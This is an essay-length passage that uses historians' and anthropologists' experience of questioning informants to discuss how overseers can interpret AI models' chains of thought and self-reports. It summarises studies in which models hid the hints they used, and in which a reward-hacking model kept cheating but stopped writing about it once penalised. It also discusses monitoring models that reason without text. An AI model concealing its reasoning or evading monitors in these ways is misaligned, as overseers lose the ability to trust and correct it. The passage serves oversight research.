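An answer that doesn't fit the question can still be false. A review of *The Night Battles* in the London Review of Books stresses that the accused knew they risked torture, exile and perhaps death, and a man suspected of witchcraft had an obvious reason to say he fought witches. The mismatch shows only that the inquisitor did not supply the idea. Ginzburg needed other evidence that peasants shared it, and he had similar accounts from many defendants. He also came across Thiess, an old man whom a Baltic court tried in the late seventeenth century. Thiess said he was a werewolf,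 born in a caul, and that he fought devils three times a year to protect the crops. No inquisitor in Friuli could have given him that idea, but a similarity across such a distance is weak evidence of a common tradition.

Ginzburg admitted that he had identified with the victims, and Wesche Lira, in *Carlos Ginzburg's Historiographic Battle*, places him firmly on their side. A historian with that sympathy may be too ready to treat a suspect's words as authentic whenever the suspect disagrees with the judge.

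### An inquisitor mistaken for an ethnographer

Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie was less cautious in *Montaillou* (1975), his portrait of a village in the Pyrenees around 1300. He relied on the register of Jacques Fournier, a bishop who conducted 578 interrogations between 1318 and 1325 in pursuit of heretics. *Becoming Ethnographic* (2009) contrasts Ginzburg's insistence on dialogue with Le Roy Ladurie's description of such records as "direct testimony".

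The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo attacked this approach in a 1986 essay, *From the Door of His Tent*. Le Roy Ladurie acknowledges at the start that Fournier was an inquisitor, but Rosaldo complains that he then writes as if the villagers had been chatting to a patient fieldworker. Rosaldo adds that comparing Fournier to an ethnographer makes the bishop's curiosity seem as respectable as a scientist's, and readers forget why he was curious.

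Rosaldo's criticism applies more strongly to some parts of the book than to others. A shepherd had little reason to lie about where he took his sheep for the winter, and Fournier had little reason to want a particular answer. Replies are less trustworthy the closer the question came to heresy. Le Roy Ladurie also often quotes villagers without the question that prompted them, so his readers can't tell a volunteered remark from a forced one. Readers have the same problem when a report quotes a model's confession without the prompt.

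### Griaule among the Dogon

People can repeat a questioner's own ideas back to him even when they aren't afraid of him. The French ethnographer Marcel Griaule admired the Dogon of Mali and wanted to prove that African societies had philosophies equal to those of ancient Greece. In 1946, over about thirty sessions, a blind elder named Ogotemmêli told him a creation myth that seemed to explain how the Dogon farmed, wove, built houses and laid out their villages. His book about these talks, *Dieu d'eau* (1948), made the Dogon famous.

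*Le Renard pâle* (1965), which his colleague Germaine Dieterlen completed after his death, contains a different, even more elaborate creation story. According to this book, the Dogon knew that Sirius has a companion star, which nobody can see without a telescope. Some readers decided that visitors from space must have told them.

The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek began long-term fieldwork near Griaule's old base in 1979 and kept going back for a decade. In *Dogon Restudied* (1991), he lists what he could not find:

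- The people he asked recognised neither creation story.
- Nobody, even among Griaule's former informants, had heard that Sirius was a double star.
- The water spirit Nommo, a creator in one book and a redeemer in the other, was neither. People feared that it would drown them.
- House plans and village layouts did not represent the human body.
- People did not recognise *nyama*, which Griaule had described as a vital force.

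The last item is a second invisible substance, which the mistranslated verb Keesing identified, *mana*, helped to produce. Griaule's teacher, Marcel Mauss, used *mana* as a general explanation of religion, and Griaule went to Africa expecting to find an equivalent.

Van Beek thinks that Griaule and his informants created the myths together without quite realizing it, and he does not accuse anyone of fraud. Griaule had the authority of a white man in a French colony, and the Dogon thought it rude to contradict a superior. He paid his informants, worked through interpreters, and relied for years on a few people who came to know what he liked. He also asked leading questions, such as "Who comes to drink the blood of the sacrifice?"

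Griaule's study of insects is the clearest example of the process. He showed people one specimen after another, expecting a separate name for each, and got 24 kinds of dung beetle, including one that lived only in the dung of grey horses. Van Beek had a similar experience when he used a colour chart to find the basic Dogon colour words. His informants cheerfully named all of its 400 or so colours, and later told him that this had been unnecessary but fun.

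Other material came from outside. In *Le Renard pâle*, Nommo dies tied to a tree with his arms outstretched, comes back to life and leads humanity's ancestors. The book's main informant, Ambara, had attended a Protestant mission since he was young. Another informant told van Beek that, when discussing Sirius, Ambara had only spoken of neighbouring stars as belonging to different "generations". Van Beek thinks Griaule supplied the rest, since he had studied astronomy in Paris and knew about Sirius's companion star.

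Van Beek returned to the subject in *Haunting Griaule* (2004), where he describes Anne Doquet's later work on Griaule's field notes. She found that the notes from the talks with Ogotemmêli were a jumble of symbols and scraps of myth, whereas in the published book each day's revelation leads neatly to the next. Kuhn was persuaded that he had understood Aristotle because his reading was coherent, but Griaule seems to have supplied much of the coherence in his book himself.

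Seven scholars commented on the 1991 article. Jacky Bouju, who had spent ten years among the Dogon, confirmed 17 of van Beek's 19 points of difference with Griaule. Paul Lane, an archaeologist, had also found no trace of *nyama* or of a unified symbolic order. Rogier Bedaux objected that failing to find something fifty years later doesn't prove it was never there. Mary Douglas thought it plausible that a few Dogon had secret knowledge, and wanted to know exactly whom van Beek had asked. *Griaule, Marcel*, an encyclopedia entry, makes a similar complaint about van Beek's lack of accountability. It prefers the view of the historian James Clifford, who thought Griaule's writings expressed a truth the Dogon had negotiated with him.

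Bedaux's objection is weaker than it looks, because descriptions of the Dogon from before 1948, including Griaule's own, still matched what van Beek saw. Fifty years of change are unlikely to have erased only the parts that Griaule discovered late. Douglas has a better case, since no survey of villagers can establish what Ogotemmêli privately believed. But Griaule presented the myths as the foundation of a whole culture, and van Beek has strong evidence against that claim.

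### What models report about themselves

Nobody can now find out what Ogotemmêli thought before Griaule spoke to him, but researchers can sometimes plant the cause of a model's answer and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In one version the user remarked that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and in another the prompt contained what looked like the grading program's answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in its chain of thought. They adjusted the results for switches that would have happened by chance.

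Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For hints that a model ought not to use, such as the answer key, the figures were 20% and 29%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

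These results are evidence against treating a chain of thought as a full account of a model's reasoning. They are weaker evidence about complicated misbehaviour, since a model may have to write out a plan with many steps in its chain of thought. The researchers also never asked the models to explain themselves.

Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, did question models directly for *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, for instance by comparing text in capitals with ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injection when there had been none.

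This is a leading question, like one an inquisitor might ask, but the trials without an injection show how often the question alone produces a yes, a control Griaule lacked. The 20% result therefore suggests that the model has some real access to its own state, although the access is unreliable and the setting highly artificial.

In another, more worrying experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. It apparently used its earlier state to decide whether it had intended the word.

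Training may improve such reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples to teach models to describe what their internal features respond to and which parts of a prompt affect their answers, which the researchers could check by experiment. The models could also do this for some new cases, and a model generally explained itself better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a model to answer plain-English questions about activations, and it could sometimes recover facts that another model had learned in training but that did not appear in the text. An oracle that answers every question needs the same controls as Griaule's insect collection, because the user may ask about something that isn't in the activations.

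### Learning by conversation

*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), by Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues, proposes conversation with a model as a method of interpreting it. Like a good teacher, the model would work out over many exchanges what its user understands and adapt its explanations, so that the user gradually gets a better picture of the model. The researchers also imagine a kind of open surgery, in which people change parts of a model's internals while asking it to explain what has changed.

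The proposal suits unfamiliar concepts well. A chess player who doesn't follow an idea can ask for another position or try out a guess and be corrected, which a fixed list of features doesn't allow. Researchers use a small version of the same approach when they train a model to use a new word and then ask it to define that word.

But the method also recreates much of Griaule's situation. The model learns what its questioner finds satisfying, and developers have usually trained it on people's ratings of its answers, which gives it something like the Dogon's courtesy. After thirty sessions, user and model could share an elegant theory that describes nothing in the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues accept part of this, saying that their method is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, and that it is hard to evaluate because the user's responses are part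 of the procedure. But the conversation can go wrong even when the model isn't deceptive, as Griaule's did although Ogotemmêli probably wasn't deceiving him.

A sensible precaution is to have the user predict what the model will do in cases the conversation didn't cover. If the model has taught him why it prefers certain chess moves, he should be able to guess its choices in positions they never discussed.

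### Whether a readable chain is a sign of pressure

Training may have put pressure on what a model writes in its chain of thought, even though no interviewer is there asking leading questions. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but often stopped writing about it. As with the records of the late trials in Friuli, nothing in the finished chain shows that the text has changed to suit its examiner.

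In 2026 researchers argued about what to infer from a readable chain of thought. Bronson Schoen thinks language drift is the default when developers reward only final answers, so he thinks an overseer who sees tidy, friendly English should suspect that the developer has shaped the chain, perhaps by accident. DeepSeek's experience supports him. Its R1-Zero model, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without worked examples, wrote chains that mixed languages and were hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. Anthropic's readable chains are poor evidence against him, because the company trained directly on the chains of earlier models, used that text to start training later ones, and mistakenly let graders see some chains in more recent training.

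1a3orn and other critics think that o3 is the exception. They find the reasoning chains of models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other companies much closer to ordinary English, although some of these models are more capable than o3. They think readability depends heavily on where training starts, and that a model that begins with readable reasoning may keep it. They also complain that Schoen's position is hard to refute, because no chain could count against it if strange chains confirm it and he can attribute every readable chain to hidden pressure. Researchers also disagree about how much of the gibberish reported from R1 came from the model and how much from badly configured servers.

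Both sides had to adjust to new evidence about o3. Schoen reported that long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in chains of thought from before o3's safety training than in those from the released model. That training included imitation of chains of thought, so OpenAI had trained the chain directly and it apparently became harder to read, which surprised Schoen. The critics can fairly say that, in the case we know most about, pressure on the chain did not produce good English. But "watchers" and "aggregator" had acquired their new uses before the safety training, so it can't have caused those. The repetitions and the shifts in meaning probably have different causes, and counting both as "weirdness" has confused the argument.

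The complaint about refutability is the critics' best point, but it also applies to their own position, because anyone can attribute a readable chain of thought to a good starting point and a strange one to a badly designed training run. Released models provide weak evidence for either position, since outsiders seldom know what the developer did to the chain.

A controlled experiment would help more. Developers could train several starting models on the same tasks, rewarding only final answers in some runs and also rewarding readable chains in others, with several random seeds for each condition. If Schoen is right, meanings should drift in most of the runs without the added reward, whichever model they started from. If the critics are right, runs that start from readable reasoning should mostly stay readable. Sullivan and Koller's small experiment partly supports each side, since reinforcement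 learning produced harder-to-read chains than imitation in only two of their three models.

For models already in use, developers could state which stages of training affected the chain of thought, including by accident, and show chains from before and after each stage. Until they do, an overseer should not take good English as evidence that the model is being candid, even though it makes the chain easier to read.

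### Rules for questioning a model

Ethnographers' experience suggests four rules, though nobody has tested them together on models. One is to begin with open questions. An overseer should ask "What did you do with the test file?" before "Did you delete the test because it was failing?", and should avoid words the model hasn't used yet. Van Beek worked out his own account of Dogon religion before he mentioned any of Griaule's ideas to his informants. He also told them that "I do not know" was an excellent answer, and an overseer can easily say the same in a prompt.

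The overseer should also repeat the question in separate sessions, so that one answer can't influence the next. He can vary the wording and sometimes reverse the question, as the Azande did with their second fowl. If the model agrees both that it knew the test was obsolete and that it didn't, its agreement isn't evidence for either claim. When van Beek asked Griaule's surviving informants to point out the special star of the *sigu* festival, one chose Venus and others said it was invisible, but they all agreed that they had learned about it from Griaule.

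Even consistent answers may have a common source. A man in van Beek's village once called a mask "the mask of the hand", which seemed to van Beek like independent support for Griaule, who had linked it to the hand of God. The man had in fact overheard a tour guide. Every session with a model draws on the same training, which may include published descriptions of how models think, so matching answers from many sessions are not independent evidence.

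Planted false premises measure how readily a model agrees. The overseer might ask why it checked the backup before deleting a file, when the log shows no such check. Suppose he wants to know whether a description $H$ of the model's reasoning is true, and the model says yes. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid H)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

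If the model accepts 90% of true descriptions and 75% of false ones, it is only 1.2 times as likely to accept a true description as a false one. An overseer who thought a description had an even chance of being true should raise that to about 55% after the model accepts it. If the model accepts only 10% of false descriptions, the overseer should raise it to 90%. The false descriptions have to be as plausible as the real suspicions, and the overseer should present them in separate sessions because the model may build on them later. A model that recognises the trick may also be more careful in those sessions than elsewhere.

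Finally, the overseer should follow up any answer that does not fit the assumptions behind the question. Ginzburg found an example in a French Jesuit's history of the Mariana Islands, published in 1700. The Jesuit gives a rebel chief a speech against the Spanish, modelled on one in Tacitus. One of the chief's complaints is that Europeans brought flies to the islands. The Jesuit mocks this complaint as absurd in a footnote, so he is unlikely to have invented it for effect.

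Suppose the overseer asks whether "aggregator" means the grader, and the model replies that it means the step that merges the partial results. The reply could still be made up, but the overseer can check whether the task had such a step and whether the word also appears in tasks without one.

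## Learning a concept for which there is no word

A model can explain "aggregator" because English has words for graders and for steps that merge results. If English has no word for a concept, even an honest answer may not help the overseer. Thomas Kuhn met this problem when reading texts from sciences that have since been abandoned. He came to think that historians can't translate such concepts and have to learn them, much as children learn their first language.

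### Kuhn and "phlogiston"

In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn distinguished translating a language from learning it. Translators know both languages and replace the words of a text with existing words in the other language. Learners may start out knowing none of the language they are learning. Quine had imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past and has to translate the word. Kuhn replied that this linguist is still learning the language, and might come to use "gavagai" perfectly without ever finding an English equivalent.

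Kuhn's main example was "phlogiston". Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn because they contain phlogiston, which escapes into the air. In their view, a candle under a glass jar goes out when the air inside can hold no more phlogiston, and a metal heated in air loses its phlogiston and turns into a dull powder, the calx. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so they thought it must be rich in phlogiston, and heating it with the calx gives back the metal. The theory also explained why metals look more alike than their ores do, since all metals were thought to contain phlogiston.

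The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that modern readers can translate such writing by working out what each phrase referred to each time it was used. When Joseph Priestley described breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was talking about oxygen. Elsewhere the phrase referred to ordinary air with extra oxygen, and "phlogiston" often referred to nothing.

Kuhn agreed that historians need to work this out, because it helps explain how Priestley could say true things in the language of a false theory. But he denied that it produces a translation. Priestley's statements support each other because he used one word throughout. If a translator writes "oxygen" in one sentence, "enriched air" in the next and leaves a gap in a third, the statements no longer support each other. The word also belongs to a small group that a student has to learn together, along with "element" and "principle"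 in senses that chemists have since dropped.

Kuhn's solution was to keep those few words and teach readers how chemists used them. Readers can learn them from the surrounding text, because most of the other words still mean what they meant then. This also avoids Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes, because the historian ends up understanding the scheme. Readers who have learned "phlogiston" this way can go beyond reciting a definition and could guess, for example, that a phlogiston chemist would expect oil or fat to restore a metal from its calx, as charcoal does.

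### Keeping two meanings in view

Someone who has learned a foreign concept still has to explain it to people who haven't. In *From the Native's Point of View* (1974), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz distinguished two kinds of concept that an ethnographer can use. The people being studied use experience-near concepts, such as "love", without effort, while specialists use experience-distant ones, such as the psychoanalyst's "object cathexis". Geertz thought an ethnographer who used only experience-near concepts would describe witchcraft as a witch would, and one who used only experience-distant concepts would describe it as a geometer would.

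In Java, Geertz found that people divided the self into *batin*, an "inside", and *lair*, an "outside". *Batin* is the flow of a person's feelings, which the Javanese thought was fundamentally the same in everyone, and *lair* is outward conduct, including speech, so translating the pair as "soul" and "body" would be wrong. People tried to smooth *batin* through meditation and *lair* through etiquette. Geertz explained the pair partly by describing a young man whose wife had suddenly died, and who greeted everyone with a fixed smile while he tried to level out his feelings.

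In Geertz's terms, "scoreboard" is experience-near because o3 uses it, and "reward hacking" is experience-distant because researchers use it. This depends only on who uses the word, not on whether a model has any experience. An overseer's report needs both kinds of word so that other people can search for the model's own word and understand from the researchers' term why the passage matters.

Sometimes both sides use the same word without noticing that they mean different things by it. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro built a method around this problem in a 2004 essay. Many Amazonian peoples say that jaguars see themselves as people and see blood as manioc beer, so a jaguar and a man who both praised the beer would be praising different drinks. Viveiros de Castro calls this an equivocation, and thinks anthropologists commit one when they assume that matching words must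 have the same meaning.

One of his examples is *txai*, which the Kaxinawá of the western Amazon use for friendly outsiders. Brazilians took it to mean "brother", but it is closer to "brother-in-law". Brothers are connected by having the same parents, whereas brothers-in-law are connected by their different relations to the same woman, who is one man's sister and the other's wife. Translating *txai* as "brother-in-law" would not help much, because few Brazilians would call a dear friend that. A translator using "controlled equivocation" shows the reader both uses and explains how they differ.

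Leaving a word untranslated can also hide the fact that it has no clear meaning. Antoine Lavoisier, whose oxygen theory replaced phlogiston, complained in the 1780s that chemists had made phlogiston so vague that it fitted any explanation they wanted. He said they gave it weight in some explanations but not in others, and let it pass through the walls of a vessel only some of the time. Anthropologists created a similar problem by leaving *mana* untranslated.

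But Lavoisier could complain only because the chemists kept to one word and he knew how they used it. Kitcher's approach, which translates each passage with whichever modern term fits, might have hidden the problem. An interpreter who keeps a foreign word should therefore give examples of where it applies and where it doesn't. If readers who have studied those examples still disagree about new cases, the word is probably hiding a confusion in either the source or the interpretation.

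### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models need new shared words. They assume that people and models have different concepts, even when they use the same names for them. A neologism could name a human concept that people want a model to use, or a concept that the model has but people lack. They compare such concepts to the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm cosiness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time and can include some hatred.

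Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's best example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network in 2017. Its activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The three would write the machine's concept as sentiment$_M$, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. This is close to a controlled equivocation, because the label keeps the familiar word but marks the machine's use as different. They give no evidence that such labels make researchers more careful, and readers may soon stop noticing a subscript.

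A useful word also has to be general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. "Thing" is too general, and a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that a complete account of a network's computations is also too specific, and that a test score is too general.

They concede that a long description might capture any concept in existing words, but reply that people who had no word for "house" would have to repeat the description every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This shows only that new words are convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. Kuhn made the stronger claim that no phrase of modern chemistry can replace "phlogiston" throughout a text.

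Others expect larger models to converge on human concepts on their own. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that the gap between machine and human concepts will probably widen as machines surpass people, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what such machines do. That doesn't quite follow, because a machine could also surpass people by calculating further with familiar concepts. There is also some evidence of convergence. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) recovered many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself.

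### Teaching a model a word, then asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. Their method has five steps:

1. They add an invented word. A model stores a list of numbers, an embedding, for every word or piece of a word it can read. The new embedding starts out with the numbers of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single".
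2. They collect examples. To a question such as "How do I get promoted?" they add "Give me a ___ answer", with the invented word in the blank. They pair this with an answer that has the quality they want and an ordinary answer that lacks it.
3. They train only the new embedding, until the model favours the first sort of answer. Every other number in the model stays frozen.
4. They ask the model what the word means, either by requesting synonyms or through twelve open questions. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condenses the answers to the open questions into a single instruction.
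5. They put the synonym or the instruction in the word's place and measure whether it has the same effect.

Because the rest of the model is frozen, the new word can only draw on abilities the model already had. The examples in the third step contain no descriptions of the word, so the model isn't repeating a definition from its training. The fifth step is the most valuable part because models' accounts of themselves can be so unreliable.

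Hewitt and colleagues score each request by how much of a gap it closes:

$$g = \frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

Here $b$ is the model's usual score on some measure, $t$ is the average score of the training examples, and $x$ is the score when the prompt contains the word or its replacement. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2, so a prompt that brought the average down to 22 would close about half the gap.

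| What the invented word stood for | The word itself | The longer description | The model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

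The longer descriptions did well on average, but a description can pass this test and still be a poor account of the word. The description for wrong answers specified confused or unhelpful replies, random words or characters, and unfinished sentences. It had a larger effect than the invented word because gibberish is not a correct answer. The description would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model had learned to make plausible mistakes.

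The synonyms may also be weaker evidence of what the model learned than they seem, because some of them probably reflect the word each embedding started from. For the invented word for short answers, Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate", and that word's embedding had started out as "accurate". For the invented word for frequent use of "like", it gave "solitary", "lone" and "single", and that embedding had started out as "single".

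One synonym, "lack", is harder to explain. In an informal experiment, Gemma listed it as a synonym for the invented word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", without the invented word, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. Its recipe for tiramisu shrank to "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training on the invented word, also gave shorter replies, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4.

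Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that works as a synonym for models although people see no connection. They may be right, but they relied on their own sense of English and report no test on other people. Others might also guess that a "lack answer" should leave things out. Any strange request might also make a model briefer, although "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, had no effect. Google made both models, so they could have picked up the association from similar data. If such synonyms are common, an overseer could read an ordinary English word in a chain of thought and miss its effect on the model.

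All seven concepts in the table have plain English names. That let the researchers judge whether a description was sensible, but it leaves open whether the method works for a concept without a name. They did train one word for a concept with no everyday name, namely answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. With this word, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But the replacement scores cover only the seven simple concepts, so they don't show whether Gemma could have explained this one.

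Overseers could try the same method on an odd word such as "illusions". They would collect chains of thought that contain it and similar chains that don't, train an invented word to produce the difference, and ask the model to describe that word. This is only a suggestion, and it would fail if the two sets of chains also differed in some other way, such as problem difficulty.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

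People can also learn a machine's concept from examples, without any description. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a network that judges positions with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took a line of play that it chose and a worse line that it had considered, and recorded the network's activations at each step of both. Let $z_t^+$ be the list of activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ the same for the worse one. They looked for a list of weights $v$ such that

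$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

Each side of the inequality is a weighted sum of the activations. At every step, the chosen line scores at least as high as the line it is compared with. The researchers preferred weights that used few activations. Each list of weights is a candidate concept, something that the chosen line has more of. They also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids. To find ideas it had learned late in training, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

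Many candidates were already familiar to people or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tried to teach each candidate to an early checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

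Then they tried to rebuild each remaining list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and separately from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A pattern that passes the second filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but some player may still have had the idea.

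The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved about four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Kuhn thought that students learn science in much this way, by working through solved problems until they see a new problem as like an old one.

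The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the scores without naming the player who got each one. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

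In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it straight away. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards, and Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept.

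Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If the standard error reflects differences between concepts, it must be at least 0.3, because the eight rises and two falls add up to 11 extra puzzles. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it comes from only four people.

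The bigger problem is that the researchers describe no control for the grandmasters, although they trained the early checkpoint on random positions as well as on examples of a concept. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might look harder for quiet, unnatural moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think that players at this level already search for such moves. They could have tested it by also giving each player puzzles from another player's concepts, before and after the lesson. If scores had risen just as much on those, it would have meant that the players had learned AlphaZero's general style.

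The researchers also found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. That might mean that people can learn a concept they can't yet put into words, as we would expect from Kuhn's account, or that some lists of weights combine several ideas. An overseer would face the same uncertainty with less skill than these four, who knew chess about as well as anyone alive.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

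The AlphaZero study's methods did not require a chain of thought, and overseers of language models may come to need such methods more. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. An ordinary model runs each of its layers once for every word, or piece of a word, that it writes. A model with recurrent depth runs some of them several times. A 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers three times does 100 layers of computation before writing each word or piece, and the intermediate results never appear as text.

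*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* contrasts Astra's looping with older recurrent networks, which carry a growing hidden state through an entire text. Repeated processing of one word presumably stops helping after some number of loops, which limits how deep the hidden reasoning can get. Jakub Pachocki had also put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could later increase the looping greatly, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). His colleague Ryan Greenblatt was already worried about Astra itself. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes him as saying that it appeared to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head".

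The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping explains the shorter chains of thought. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* ("A detailed guide to GPT-6 Astra") summarises his argument that better models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. Luna, one of OpenAI's earlier models, needed 80% more text than the related model Sol to perform about as well, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. His argument is a reasonable explanation of shorter chains, but it doesn't explain how a model could solve a hard problem with no chain at all.

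OpenAI has since said more about monitoring than about Astra's design. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Fortune (2026) reports that he promised to share more details of the architecture, and that he expected monitoring could get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

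- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better training on text makes them much more capable even when they write no chain of thought.

Looping is not among these reasons. But in November, a study by OpenAI, with Pachocki among its authors, found that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does getting better at predicting text. So architecture can matter, even if it isn't the main cause. OpenAI could measure how much looping contributed to Astra's abilities by comparing two models with the same training data and computing budget, only one of which loops.

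Archaeologists who study people without writing can recover the order of a toolmaker's blows, including the failed ones, by fitting stone flakes back onto the block they came from. They learn the procedure this way, but not what the maker called it. An overseer with no chain of thought to read would also have to work from the AI's actions, its answers and whatever its activations reveal.

| Technique | What it starts from |
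|---|---|
| Tracing a word or concept, paraphrasing, removing or replacing odd words | A written chain of thought |
| Comparing two readings of a model's behaviour, studying its mistakes | Actions and answers |
| Questioning the model | Its replies |
| Training an invented word and testing the model's description of it | Example answers, the model's replies and access to its embeddings |
| Tracing features, or training another model to answer questions about activations | Activations |
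| Extracting concepts and teaching them as with AlphaZero | Activations, better and worse attempts, and examples for people to study |

The AlphaZero method would need changes to work on a language model. AlphaZero's search supplied rejected lines of play to compare with the chosen ones. For a language model, researchers could compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, but these may differ in style and length as well as in the idea behind them. In a looped model, the same layer may do different work on each pass, so researchers would probably need to record each pass separately.

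Pachocki hopes to combine both kinds of evidence by training monitors with direct access to a model's internals. Researchers can start while chains of thought are still fairly readable. They could find the activations that accompany "scoreboard" when the word refers to a grader, then look for the same pattern when the model writes nothing about grading. They would have to repeat the comparison on later checkpoints, because further training can change what the pattern means.

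## Testing whether a reconstruction is right

Someone who thinks he has learned an unfamiliar concept needs a way to check whether he is right, and historians don't always have one. The anthropologists Marshall Sahlins and Gananath Obeyesekere argued for years about how Hawaiians had understood Captain James Cook, and neither found evidence that the other had to accept.

### Captain Cook and the god Lono

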